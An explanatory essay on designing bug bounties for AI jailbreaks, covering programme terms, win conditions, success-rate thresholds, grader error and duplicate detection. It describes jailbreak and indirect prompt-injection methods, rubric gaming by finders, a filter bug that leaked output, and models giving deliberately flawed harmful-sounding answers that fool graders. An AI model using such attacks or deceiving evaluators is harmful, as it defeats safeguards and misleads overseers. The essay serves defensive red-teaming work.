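# Designing Bug Bounties for AI Systems: Duplicate Reports, Multiple Identities and Payout Rules

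## What an AI bug bounty is and how current programmes work

In a bug bounty, an organisation pays outsiders for reports of flaws in its systems, through either a standing offer or a timed contest. Software companies have run bug bounties since the 1990s. The organisation that runs the programme and pays the rewards is the host, and a person or team that submits a report is a finder. An AI bug bounty covers products built on machine-learning models. Some flaws in these products are familiar from older software, such as a chatbot showing one customer another customer's files. The main flaw with no close counterpart in older software is the jailbreak, an input or technique that makes a model give output its safeguards should block.

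Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, collected the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. They found that 40% ran a bounty, about 16% accepted reports without paying, and 36% had no public channel for reports. Only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

The rules are hard to write because a host that pays for each new flaw also pays for reports that only appear to describe one. Most of the detail in a programme's terms is meant to prevent those mistaken payments.

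### From report to payment

Suppose a finder, Ana, notices that a chatbot refuses a dangerous chemistry question when she asks it plainly but answers when she reframes it. Her reframing is a jailbreak. If it also gets answers to nearly every other forbidden question she tries, it is a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. Hosts need a practical test for "wide range". Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) uses a fixed set of harmful biological questions, which the company gives to accepted participants, and a technique has to get answers to them.

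Ana writes up the steps, attaches the transcripts and files her report. Many hosts take reports through a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, which runs the bounty for them. The host then does triage, a first check of whether the report is valid, in scope, new and serious.

Scope is often the quickest of these to settle. When OpenAI (2026) opened its public Safety Bug Bounty, it assigned triage to a safety team and a security team, which could pass reports between the safety and security programmes. Validity takes longer. A grader, who may be a person or a program, decides whether the model's output meets the win condition, the test a report must pass to earn a reward. Hosts tend to rate seriousness on a standard scale and then adjust the rating. Under the older terms of its security bounty, OpenAI took its initial rating from Bugcrowd's taxonomy of flaws and could then adjust it for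 likelihood or impact. If it lowered the rating, it had to give the finder a detailed explanation.

A duplicate is a report of a flaw that the host already knows about or that another report also describes. If Ben filed the same recasting on Monday and Ana files hers on Tuesday, Ana's is a duplicate. Hosts commonly pay nothing for duplicates. In its criteria for AI products, Google (2023) ruled out rewards for issues it already knew about. In its security terms, OpenAI promises credit only to the first person to report a unique flaw that leads to a change in code or configuration.

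If the host accepts Ana's report, it decides how much to pay her. Anthropic uses a sliding scale and pays more when the jailbreak produced more detailed and accurate answers. A Google panel compares the company's reward tables for abuse and for security and pays the higher amount, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. The host also tries to fix the flaw, before or after it pays.

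Ana might try to be paid more than once for the same discovery. If she files the recasting first as a flaw in handling chemistry questions and again as a flaw in handling biology questions, she is splitting. If she files it under her own name and twice more from accounts in invented names, the copies are sybil submissions, a term from computer security for one person posing as many. If she shares the recasting with Ben and Chidi, who are real people, and all three claim to have found it alone, that is collusion.

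How well these tricks work depends on the payout rule, the formula that sets payments for a group of duplicate reports. If only the earliest report earns money, Ana gains nothing by submitting copies under invented names or through friends, because three copies earn no more than one. If every reporter in the group gets an equal share, the extra copies can increase her earnings considerably. Splitting pays under either rule unless triage catches it.

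### What separates a jailbreak from a software bug

Researchers disagree about whether AI flaws need their own bounty rules, and Piao and colleagues describe both positions. One is that the existing rules for software bounties still apply because the mechanism behind a flaw hardly matters. For example, a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whether it works through a database query or a language model. The other position is that AI flaws exploit statistical rules that a model has inferred from data, which older threat models never covered.

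The first view seems right for data leaks, and hosts act on it. All nine policies in the study that mention unauthorised data access through an AI system put it in scope. Jailbreaks fit the old rules much less well.

One difficulty is that a language model usually chooses its words partly by chance, so a prompt that produces a harmful answer now may be refused a minute later. Most software bugs fail the same way each time an engineer repeats the steps. Suppose a jailbreak works on one attempt in five and a grader tries it three times. The chance of three refusals is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so the grader will reject a real finding slightly more often than not. An attacker with the same prompt can keep trying until it works. The host therefore has to decide how often a technique must work before it counts. Five of the vendors that Piao and colleagues studied, including Meta, instead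 gave poor reproducibility as a reason to exclude some AI flaws altogether.

A second difference is how flaws are repaired. When someone reports a missing permission check, an engineer adds the check and closes the report. A jailbreak works through a model's learned weights, which are billions of numbers, and nobody can identify the wrong one. OpenAI's older security terms exclude model safety issues from the bounty on the grounds that they are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". In software, a host can often tell whether two reports describe the same bug by checking whether one patch fixes both. Without a patch, the host loses its most convenient test for duplicates and the usual evidence that a report was worth paying for.

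Variants are also easy to produce. Once Ana's recasting works, she can change the wording, the language or the cover story and have fifty prompts by the evening, and a language model could write them faster. A software exploit also comes in many versions, but they all rely on the same faulty line of code, which shows that they are the same bug. If a host paid $500 for every working prompt and checked only that the wording was new, Ana's fifty versions would earn $25,000 for one idea. So the host must decide whether it is paying for a prompt, a technique or a defeated safeguard. Because variants take so little effort, splitting one finding into many reports is the easiest form of gaming to attempt. Variants also fill the triage queue even when nobody means to cheat.

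Finally, a mitigation may be partial. Retraining a model or tightening a filter may cut a technique's success rate from 60% to 5% without eliminating it. Google acknowledges in its policy that fully mitigating jailbreaks may be infeasible. OpenAI describes its GPT-6 Astra model as "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas a security team that had fixed a permission check would say the hole was closed. Partial mitigations make triage harder. Suppose Ana returns a month after the update with a slightly altered version of her old recasting, and it works one time in twenty. If the host treats it as a known issue and refuses to pay, finders will stop reporting gaps in its mitigations, but if it pays in full, they will learn to hold techniques back and resubmit them after every update.

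### The programmes on offer in 2026

The earliest mention of AI that Piao and colleagues found in a bounty policy dates from December 2018, when Tripadvisor declared its AI product out of scope. In 2021 Twitter ran a contest that paid for demonstrations of bias in its photo-cropping algorithm. OpenAI opened its security bounty in April 2023, and a day later Fortune (2023) reported 14 identified flaws and an average payout of $1,287.50. Jailbreak bounties came later, with Anthropic offering up to $15,000 in August 2024 for universal jailbreaks in domains such as chemical and biological weapons. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared seven developers and listed only Anthropic as paying for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI began paying for them that same month through its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025).

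The range has widened since. In addition to its security bounty, OpenAI now runs a public and a private programme for AI safety. The public programme covers abuse of AI agents (systems that browse, click and act for a user), leaks of the company's proprietary information, and evasion of account controls such as bans. Its top reward is $7,500, according to SecurityWeek. The private programme began as a series of short challenges on biological risk. In July 2026, OpenAI made it permanent and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026).

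Google's programme pays for attacks that change a victim's account or data, extract sensitive information or steal a model's parameters, and pays more for flaws in its flagship products. SecurityWeek puts the highest listed reward at $20,000, and bonuses can raise that to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

Gray Swan is a security start-up that tests other companies' models and runs Arena, a platform where people compete for prizes by attacking those models. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, describes Gray Swan's largest competition so far, which Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored. Contestants attempted indirect prompt injection by hiding instructions in web pages or forum posts, hoping an agent would read and obey them.

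Hosts revise these terms often, so each row carries its date.

| Programme | What earns a reward | Top reward | Who may enter | Date of terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaks of proprietary information, evasion of account controls. General jailbreaks are out of scope | $7,500 | The public | March 2026 |
| OpenAI: Bio Bounty Program | A universal jailbreak that defeats a fixed biosafety challenge, on GPT-5.6 and later models | $50,000 | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement | July 2026 |
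| Anthropic: Model Safety Bug Bounty | A novel universal jailbreak that yields detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions | $35,000 | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement | March 2026 |
| Google: AI Vulnerability Reward Program | Attacks on a user's account or data, theft of model parameters and similar flaws. Policy-violating output is out of scope | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | The public | October 2025 |
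| Gray Swan: Arena contest on indirect prompt injection | Hijacking an AI agent through content it reads | $300,000 in prizes altogether | The public | October 2026 |

Programmes open to anyone pay mostly for flaws that could harm someone other than the user. Those that pay for jailbreaks require an application and cover only biology. The largest single payouts are still for conventional security flaws. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reported in November that OpenAI had raised the maximum payout of its security bounty, which is now about 23 times that of its public safety bounty.

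### Why hosts keep ordinary jailbreaks out

Excluding jailbreaking is common. Piao and colleagues found eleven policies that mentioned it, and eight of those put it out of scope. The sample is small and the study predates OpenAI's safety bounty, but that programme also excludes jailbreaking.

Vendors gave several reasons for refusing some kinds of AI flaws. Eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the supposed attack was expected model behaviour, and four accepted the risk as low. Google says it excludes jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session. In prompt injection, by contrast, an attacker's text makes someone else's agent act against its owner. A person who gets a chatbot to swear has harmed nobody, and OpenAI rules out jailbreaks that produce rude language or facts anyone could find with a search engine.

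Another reason is that the programme exists "to reward for bug fixes", as OpenAI told participants, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*. An eligible issue must come with clear steps that would address it. OpenAI will consider other flaws case by case if they open a direct path to user harm, but only if they also have a discrete remedy. Jailbreaks rarely have one, so this exception does little for the people who find them.

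Cost probably matters too, though hosts say less about it. Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that in the company's first Arena contest, in September 2024, contestants broke some models within minutes and usually broke the best-guarded ones within about a day. The Arena's community grew to around 15,000 people. If one in ten of them had sent a host one valid jailbreak at $250 each, the host would have owed $375,000, not counting the time spent checking reports, and would have learned mainly that its model was easy to jailbreak.

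Biological weapons are a different case because the harm falls on third parties and a single working technique could be enough to cause it. The narrow subject also lets the host write a fixed list of questions in advance, which gives graders something definite to check. In August 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) called for one prompt that would get answers to ten questions, and offered a smaller prize of $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answers with several prompts. By April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) had cut the list to five questions and dropped the separate prize, leaving rewards for partial success to the company's discretion.

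A remedy is also easier to find when a bounty targets a dedicated safeguard, because the company can adjust the safeguard without rebuilding the model behind it. Anthropic limits its bounty to jailbreaks that get past its Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes as a system that follows a list of principles about permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic also wants to test whether its monitoring detects attacks, and to bring jailbreaks that already circulate in public into one legitimate channel.

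These programmes are private because the test questions are sensitive and a successful report contains the material the safeguard is meant to withhold. A host therefore has good reason to know who is taking part.

### The objection that this is too narrow

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, argues against the present division. According to the essay, developers already test their models heavily before release, so any later harm from a careful developer's model will come through a flaw those tests missed, and outsiders are the ones in a position to find it. Many outsiders already hunt for jailbreaks and post them on social media for fun. Ordinary users also find flaws by accident, in realistic conditions that no test team would think to set up, and an application form filters these people out.

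The essay recommends that every developer reward at least those cases where a model gives substantial help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks, though it does not ask them to pay for rude language. It also recommends that hosts open their programmes to public submissions as far as they can, make private programmes easier to join, and consider using language models as graders to keep the cost of checking down. Some of its criticisms are now out of date. For example, it criticises OpenAI's biology bounty for covering one model for about three months, but OpenAI has since made the programme permanent and extended it to later models.

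The objection is hard to answer for dangerous information. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak that yields help with cyberattacks has no clear claim to a reward from any of the five programmes in the table. The two private programmes focus on biology, OpenAI and Google exclude jailbreaks from their public ones, and Gray Swan's contest was about hijacking agents. Yet OpenAI reports that it significantly strengthened GPT-6 Astra's protections against harmful cyber actions, so it plainly regards the danger as real. According to the essay, Anthropic's August 2024 programme did cover cybersecurity, which suggests that a host can write a workable challenge for it.

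The argument that jailbreaks have no fix has weakened as well. OpenAI says part of its evidence for Astra's robustness comes from a programme of finding and fixing jailbreaks through internal and external testing. Hosts also want reports they won't pay for. OpenAI's older terms direct finders to a form and say its researchers use the submissions to improve the model, and Google asks people to report bad output through its products. Both companies evidently see some value in ordinary jailbreak reports but doubt that a bounty is the right way to get them. For minor jailbreaks they have a fair case, because they risk paying for endless variants.

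That case depends on jailbreaks being plentiful, and they may be getting scarcer. Gray Swan's chief executive says that developers have made their models substantially more robust since 2024 and that fewer people now have the skill and motivation to attack them. With fewer valid reports, programmes would pay out less and learn more from each one. But invalid reports could keep arriving, and somebody would still have to read them.

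OpenAI's public programme has paid few rewards, and it is unclear why. A few days after the launch, DIGIT found two rewarded reports on Bugcrowd, with an average payout of $500. The essay later found six, with an average payout of $250 over the previous three months, which was the minimum. Its author thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are robust, but adds that too few people may know of the programme, or that OpenAI may be interpreting its rules narrowly to save money. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right because OpenAI does not publish which reports it rejected or why.

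## Writing a win condition that can be checked

A host that promises to pay for "harmful output" will end up arguing with finders about what the phrase means. A usable win condition replaces it with a test that two graders could run separately and expect to agree on. The private biology programmes come closest to this. OpenAI's April 2026 challenge required a single prompt that worked on a fixed set of questions, from a clean chat and without triggering moderation. Anthropic scores the answers to its questions with a rubric that covers detail and accuracy. Each condition blocks a different way of collecting a universal-jailbreak reward for a weaker jailbreak.

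### What each condition rules out

A fixed question set stops finders from choosing their own questions. Without one, Ana would report whichever question the model answered most readily and insist that the answer was dangerous. The choice matters because questions differ widely in difficulty. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's 2024 bounty, which used ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. More than 30 reports contained a passing answer to the easiest question, but only four contained one to the hardest. The paper recommends questions that a malicious person would need answered to make progress. The questions must also be safe to hand out, since hundreds of people may see them.

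The one-prompt rule excludes a finder who writes a separate trick for each question. OpenAI's 2025 challenge had a smaller prize for that weaker result. The rule also makes checking simple, because the grader can use the same text with every question. Read literally, though, it excludes attacks that build up over several messages, which some of Anthropic's participants used. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak more loosely, as a prompting strategy that works on the vast majority of questions in a subject. This definition covers more of the attacks a real adversary might try, but the grader has to decide whether five differently worded prompts count as one strategy.

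Starting from a clean chat, meaning a new conversation with nothing in it, rules out answers that depend on something the finder said or uploaded earlier and left out of the report. It also gives the grader the same starting point as the finder. For the same reason, the host should name the exact model version and settings, and switch off any memory of past conversations.

The moderation condition excludes answers that the host's own safeguards caught. Its wording needs care, because a filter may flag an answer only after part of it has reached the finder's screen. In Anthropic's 2024 bounty, one report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but the company traced the result to an implementation error that let participants receive up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) after the filter had flagged harmful content. That report would probably not qualify under OpenAI's wording. Any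 host would still want to know about such an error, and hosts can pay for these reports through their security bounties.

A vague or useless answer could still meet these four conditions, so Anthropic adds a rubric. Sharma and colleagues explain that the company first asks a model without safeguards each question. A language model turns its answers into a list of key points, and a grading model checks how many of those points appear in the finder's answer. To pass, the finder's answer must score at least half the average of the answers from the model without safeguards. If those average 8 points, Ana's needs at least 4.

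The pass mark greatly affects how many questions a report passes. Of the 113 reports in 2024, nine passed more than six questions. When Sharma and colleagues raised the mark to the full detail of an unguarded model's answers, no report passed more than five. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes later rounds with eight questions. Anthropic kept the 50% mark but eventually added a bonus, multiplying the reward by 1.05 for each additional answer that reached 75%.

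The win condition should check that answers are accurate as well as detailed, because some jailbreaks make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two such jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 using graduate-level science questions. The model scored 74.2% without a jailbreak, 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. A finder can therefore bypass a safeguard and still get little that a malicious person could use.

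A rubric score also doesn't show who supplied the content. Someone could paste dangerous facts into a prompt and get the model to repeat them. Gray Swan's rules for a 2025 contest at DEF CON, a hacking conference, excluded this by requiring the model itself to produce most of the harmful material.

### The 2024 DEF CON exercise

A year before that contest, DEF CON hosted an exercise without a question set. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 people spent two days looking for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They filed 200 reports and earned $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool. To win, a participant had to prove that the model failed to meet a claim in its published documentation. The organisers had deliberately included claims that no model could meet. Judges assessed whether each flaw was significant, supported by the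 evidence and contrary to the documentation.

The judges came from the Allen Institute and its partner, the UL Research Institutes, and treated each report as a small scientific paper. They made quick checks first and gave a full review only to reports that passed. They returned most reports at the first stage, often because the report showed a single example of a known kind of failure. An AI system sometimes fails by chance, so the judges wanted evidence of a pattern rather than one bad answer.

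Many participants were used to security bugs, where one working example is enough. During the first day, the organisers introduced a $50 reward for an interesting single prompt, alongside $500 for a systematic failure. Participants could then mass-produce individual jailbreaks at $50 each, and by the end of the day the judges had stopped paying the $50 for them. One security engineer who had relied on single prompts resented the change but later won two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments. They recommend some recognition for single examples, with limits.

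The organisers' software recorded every prompt and output, so participants could not report the model's failures and hide its refusals. Spot checks still found reports whose arguments did not match their data. While processing reports, the judges also discovered that OLMo's safety filter was set more permissively than they had expected. When it detected a harmful request, it passed the model an added instruction to refuse, which did not guarantee a refusal.

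Some reports needed specialist judges. A participant with a background in policy research showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong. The organisers amended the documentation to exclude that use. McGregor and colleagues suggest that an organisation should consider prohibiting any use for which it lacks the expertise to judge reports.

### How often a technique must work

The DEF CON judges asked for a pattern but set no numerical threshold. OpenAI's public programme requires agent hijacking to succeed at least 50% of the time. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* calls this bar far too high, since a terrorist group would need only one successful jailbreak. The essay also quotes an exception in OpenAI's terms for less reliable attacks with a high impact, provided the finder can show that the result was not a fluke.

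Whatever the threshold, a grader can only estimate a success rate from a limited number of runs. Suppose Ana's technique works 20% of the time, and the host tests it four times and pays if at least two runs succeed. The chance of no successes is 0.8⁴, or 41%. The chance of exactly one is 4 × 0.2 × 0.8³, also 41%, which leaves an 18% chance of passing. If Ana submits the technique five times and the tests are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.82⁵, or 37%. She therefore has a 63% chance of earning at least one reward, even though her technique falls well short of the threshold.

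The host could keep the same pass mark and run more trials. The table compares "2 of 4 runs" with "10 of 20 runs".

| True success rate | Passes "2 of 4", one submission | Passes "2 of 4" at least once in five | Passes "10 of 20", one submission | Passes "10 of 20" at least once in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 63% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| 40% | 52% | 98% | 24% | 75% |
| 50% | 69% | over 99% | 59% | 99% |
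| 60% | 82% | over 99% | 87% | over 99% |

The longer test nearly eliminates lucky passes for a technique that works 20% of the time. It is much less effective against one that works 40% of the time, which still has a three in four chance of earning a reward if Ana can submit it five times.

Each test should therefore be stricter when the host permits more submissions. Let q be the chance that a technique the host wants to reject passes one test, and let k be the number of submissions. The chance of at least one pass is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ, which is close to k × q when q is small. To keep the chance of a pass below 5% over five submissions, the host needs a q of about 1%. For a technique that works 20% of the time, requiring at least 2 successes in 4 runs gives a q of 18%, while requiring at least 8 in 16 gives 0.7%, so sixteen runs are enough.

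For techniques closer to the threshold, the host also needs a rule on resubmission. One workable rule is to fix the number of runs in advance and add any retest of an unchanged technique to its earlier results. If Ana's technique succeeds in 6 of 20 runs and then in 12 of 20, its record is 18 of 40 and it fails, although the second batch alone would have passed. If she materially changes the technique, it gets a new record. The host has to attach the record to the technique rather than the account, or Ana could start again under another name.

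Requiring success on several questions at once makes a win even harder. If a technique succeeds on each question 80% of the time, independently, it will succeed on all five in a single pass 33% of the time and on all ten only 11% of the time. OpenAI cut its list from ten questions to five, which roughly tripled such a technique's chance of passing on one attempt.

The essay is right that a 50% success rate is a poor measure of danger. A technique that works 20% of the time gives an attacker an 89% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If a thousand agents read a web page containing a hijacking attack that works 20% of the time, it would take over about 200 of them. The better argument for a high threshold is that it screens out flukes with few runs, but a host can also screen them out with more runs and a lower threshold. If the rule requires at least 6 successes in 40 runs, a technique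 that works 20% of the time passes 84% of the time, while one that works 5% of the time passes only 1.4% of the time.

That rule would suit dangerous attacks better than the 50% threshold, and if the host did the runs itself, the finder would not have to prove the rate. But forty runs on each of five questions produce 200 answers to grade for a single report, so the host will almost certainly need an automated grader.

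### How graders fail

Repeated runs average out the model's randomness but not a grader's consistent errors. If a grader mistakes a certain kind of harmless answer for a dangerous one, it will probably do so in all forty runs.

One such mistake is to accept an answer that looks dangerous but is wrong. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) shows that some models respond to jailbreaks with harmful-sounding instructions that are deliberately flawed. These answers fooled every popular jailbreak grader in the study, and more capable models wrote more convincing ones. The host has to decide in advance whether such an answer counts. The Effective Altruism Forum essay proposes rewarding a model's attempt to help with something obviously very harmful even if the information is inaccurate, because the attempt shows that the safeguard failed. But a false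 answer may protect the public by wasting an attacker's time. A host that wants to measure real danger should pay the full reward only for accurate answers, so someone with the relevant expertise must check them.

Finders can also exploit the grading rubric. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful participants in 2024 had mainly done this. Some reworded the questions until they were close to harmless, while the answers still matched enough of the key points. Others got the model to write answers so long that they accumulated points. Anthropic paid for any answer that reached half the unguarded score, so these tactics could earn money without producing much dangerous help. In later automated tests, the researchers added a check that the output answered the original harmful question. A bounty rubric should include the same check.

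Repeated attempts can have the same effect even when the finder doesn't intend to cheat. If a grader wrongly accepts 1% of harmless answers, a finder who submits 300 different ones has a 95% chance of getting at least one accepted. Gray Swan's 2025 contest allowed unlimited attempts with immediate verdicts, though it banned scripts and bots. A host that offers instant feedback should use a separate check before it pays.

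Recent measurements suggest that grader error is often much higher than 1%. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four automated graders with the majority verdict of three people on 596 answers. A classifier trained for the task caught 97% of the harmful answers, but about 16% of the answers it flagged were harmless. The other three graders, all general-purpose chat models, wrongly flagged fewer answers but caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful ones. These three also reversed 57% to 100% of their correct flags when Gao put harmless framing around the same dangerous text. Models often add disclaimers to their answers unprompted, so a grader with this weakness could reject valid reports from honest finders.

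Even the classifier would make many errors on a typical bounty queue. Gao's figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless answers. If ten of every hundred reports were valid, a grader with those error rates would accept nearly all ten and about 14 of the 90 invalid ones, so more than half of the payments would go to invalid reports.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested graders on harder material. Its researchers attacked four open models with five methods, and people labelled about 6,600 of the resulting answers. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four published graders did little better than chance. Combining graders did not solve the problem, because sometimes nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict. Another automated grader had already flagged all the labelled answers as harmful, so the study provides little evidence about easy refusals.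 But answers that one grader has already flagged are much like the ones a finder would choose to submit.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), by contrast, reports that its automated grader agreed with the researchers' own labels on 91% of 80 answers, which they picked as likely to be borderline. The grader was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger commercial model, whereas Gao and *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested only open graders, most of them small. A host that uses a current frontier model may well do better than those two studies suggest, but it should measure the error rate on its own reports before relying on the grader.

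Experts disagree as well. For *FUSE* (2026), three specialists in chemical and biological safety independently scored 50 harmful responses and 50 records of how models defended themselves. Their agreement on the verdicts for harmful responses was 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One of the three was consistently stricter. The automated grader ranked the responses in roughly the same order as the experts but scored their harmfulness about 18 points higher, though the gap was smaller for the most harmful responses. If a host based its pass mark on expert scores but used that grader to judge submissions, it would pay too often, mostly for milder responses.

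A specific rubric reduces disagreement. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of errors in clinical notes, two models from the same family rated severity without a rubric and reached an agreement of only 0.18, while two graders from different families reached 0.66 with one. Narrow questions also help, since "does the answer name the correct temperature?" is easier to settle than "is the answer dangerous?" In *SWE Atlas* (2026), one model graded the same coding answers five times against narrow criteria and gave the same verdict all five times on 99.2% of them. Neither study involved jailbreaks, and a consistent grader can still be wrong.

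### Questions the finder has not seen

A finder who knows the five questions can tune a prompt to them. The prompt may then work on all five but fail on most others, so it is not universal. To detect this, the host can withhold some questions and test the prompt on them after the report arrives. If a tuned prompt works on all five known questions but only half of the others on the subject, its chance of working on five withheld questions is 1 in 32, or about 3%.

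Complete secrecy would make the test hard to prepare for. Cunningham and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that giving participants test questions with their rubrics improved the quality of submissions. For its later rounds, the company replaced four of the eight target questions and gave participants the previous questions and rubrics to practise on. A host could go further by sharing old questions with their rubrics and current questions without them, and holding back a few more questions for the final check. It should choose the held-out questions before the programme opens, so that nobody can accuse it of picking harder ones to avoid a large payment.

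The questions need testing too. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, includes an example in which two microbiologists with doctorates wrote the rubric. Two others independently checked the questions and rubric, and the team threw out the five questions they disagreed on. A bounty host has even more reason to do this, because a finder could lose $50,000 over a badly written question.

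### Human review and appeals

Given these error rates, an automated grader should sort reports, and people should decide which ones to pay. For a large reward, the host could have two experts score the answers independently and call in a third if they disagree. *FUSE* kept the automated scores and the names of the models off its experts' score sheets, and a host should do the same so that the automated scores do not sway the reviewers. People make some of the same mistakes as automated graders. When Gao had two annotators check 80 answers that had fooled the graders, harmless framing misled one annotator twice.

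Reviewing only the accepted claims would miss valid reports that the grader rejected. The host can check a random sample of rejections and let finders appeal. In Gray Swan's 2025 contest, participants could appeal the automated verdict to company staff and invited security experts, who reviewed disputed cases after the contest closed and made the final decision. At the 2024 DEF CON exercise, volunteers took the participants' side and helped them discuss problems with the judges. Anthropic's published terms for its biology bounty don't mention appeals and leave the decision to the company's sole discretion.

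An ongoing programme has no closing date, so it needs deadlines for appeals and for replies to them. Someone who did not make the original decision should review each appeal and give a reason that cites a specific rubric item. The reviewer should judge the answers already on file, because new runs would give a technique that works 20% of the time another chance to pass by luck. If the reviewer finds a fault in the rubric, the host should correct it and regrade every earlier report that failed on the same item, including those whose finders never appealed.

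## Deciding whether two reports describe the same flaw

A report that meets the win condition also has to describe a new flaw. In software, judges usually decide this by checking whether two reports share a cause. Code4rena is a platform where finders compete to audit smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. Its *Judging criteria* treats two findings as duplicates if they have the same root cause, meaning that a reasonable fix for the cause would stop both. If Ana uses a faulty line of code to freeze an account and Ben uses the same line to empty it, they have found one flaw, and the judge scores it by Ben's more serious result.

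The bounty platform Intigriti uses a similar rule. Its chief hacker officer, quoted in *Preventing the growing costs of repeat and duplicate bug bounty submissions* (Barlow, 2025), suggests asking whether the fix for the first report would have fixed the second. If the same mistake appears in two places and each needs its own fix, the reports are not duplicates.

Google tracks flaws separately from reports. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's reviewers turn reports into "product bugs", which they send to the teams responsible. Most reports produce no product bugs, and some produce several. Reviewers mark two product bugs as duplicates if they trace them to the same underlying problem. Two reports can therefore overlap only in part, and a finder can be the first to report one bug but not another in the same report.

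### Why a model has no obvious root cause

The software rule works because engineers can usually agree on what a reasonable fix would be. A jailbreak has no faulty line of code, and people can describe its cause at almost any level of detail. Saying that the model answered a request it should have refused is accurate but doesn't help with triage, because it makes all jailbreaks one flaw. Attributing the jailbreak to the exact wording of the prompt is also accurate but no more helpful, since every prompt would then be a separate flaw.

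What counts as a "reasonable" fix also matters more for a model than for a smart contract. A host could stop every chemistry jailbreak by having its model refuse all chemistry questions, and all those jailbreaks would then share a fix. Most people would call that fix unreasonable, but a milder version might refuse one harmless chemistry question in fifty. Whether two jailbreaks are duplicates would then depend on how many refusals of harmless questions the host will accept.

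Google's method is also poorly suited to distinguishing jailbreaks. If a host filters both the inputs and outputs of its model, a successful jailbreak has bypassed both filters and the model's own training. Reviewers could record these as three product bugs, but every other successful jailbreak would link to the same three.

### Four tests for jailbreaks

The easiest test is to compare wording. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), which presents a dataset of jailbreaks arranged by date, searched for copies of 76 known prompts by comparing the first 150 characters. A finder can defeat that check by adding a new opening sentence.

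Fuzzy hashing is more tolerant of small edits. It gives each text a fingerprint that changes only slightly when the text changes slightly, then scores the similarity of two fingerprints from 0 to 100. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (2026) used this method to find near-copies among malware-detection rules. On a deliberately difficult test set, a cut-off score of 65 worked best, with an F1 of 0.77. F1 combines false matches and missed matches into one number, where 1 is perfect. Jailbreak prompts are looser in form than malware rules, so a host might get worse results. A translation shares hardly any characters with the original, and a full paraphrase shares few, so the wording test tends to count too many flaws.

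A host can instead use a published list to label the technique in each report, and treat reports with the same labels as duplicates. *SoK: PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) sorts prompt injection into six classes, 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. It leaves out datasets that contain only jailbreaks, but many of the techniques can be used for both prompt injection and jailbreaking. On 300 attacks, a language model's technique labels were fairly consistent with those of one of the paper's researchers, with an F1 of 0.92.

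Choosing how fine the labels should be is difficult. Damianakis and Psounis labelled 4,663 attacks from public benchmarks and found that 99% included instruction manipulation, their broadest class. A host that matched reports on any shared class would therefore reject almost all of them as duplicates. If it required identical sets of techniques, it would count 631 different flaws in the same sample. Ana could also make an old jailbreak look new by adding a technique that has no effect, such as a line of flattery. The host can catch this by running the prompt without the addition. If the prompt works just as well, the addition should not count.

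Taxonomies also differ in how they define a technique. Damianakis and Psounis leave the attacker's request out of their labels. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) treats two attacks as the same technique if they share certain components, even if the wording differs, but those components include what the attacker wants. Applied strictly, this definition would let Ana file one trick twice, as a chemistry flaw and as a biology flaw. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found incompatible taxonomies across 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, so a host that uses this test should publish the exact taxonomy it will apply.

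Text embeddings may let the host avoid the argument over labels. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The host converts each report into an embedding and groups the reports whose embeddings are close together. It should first remove the forbidden question from each prompt, or it will group reports by subject.

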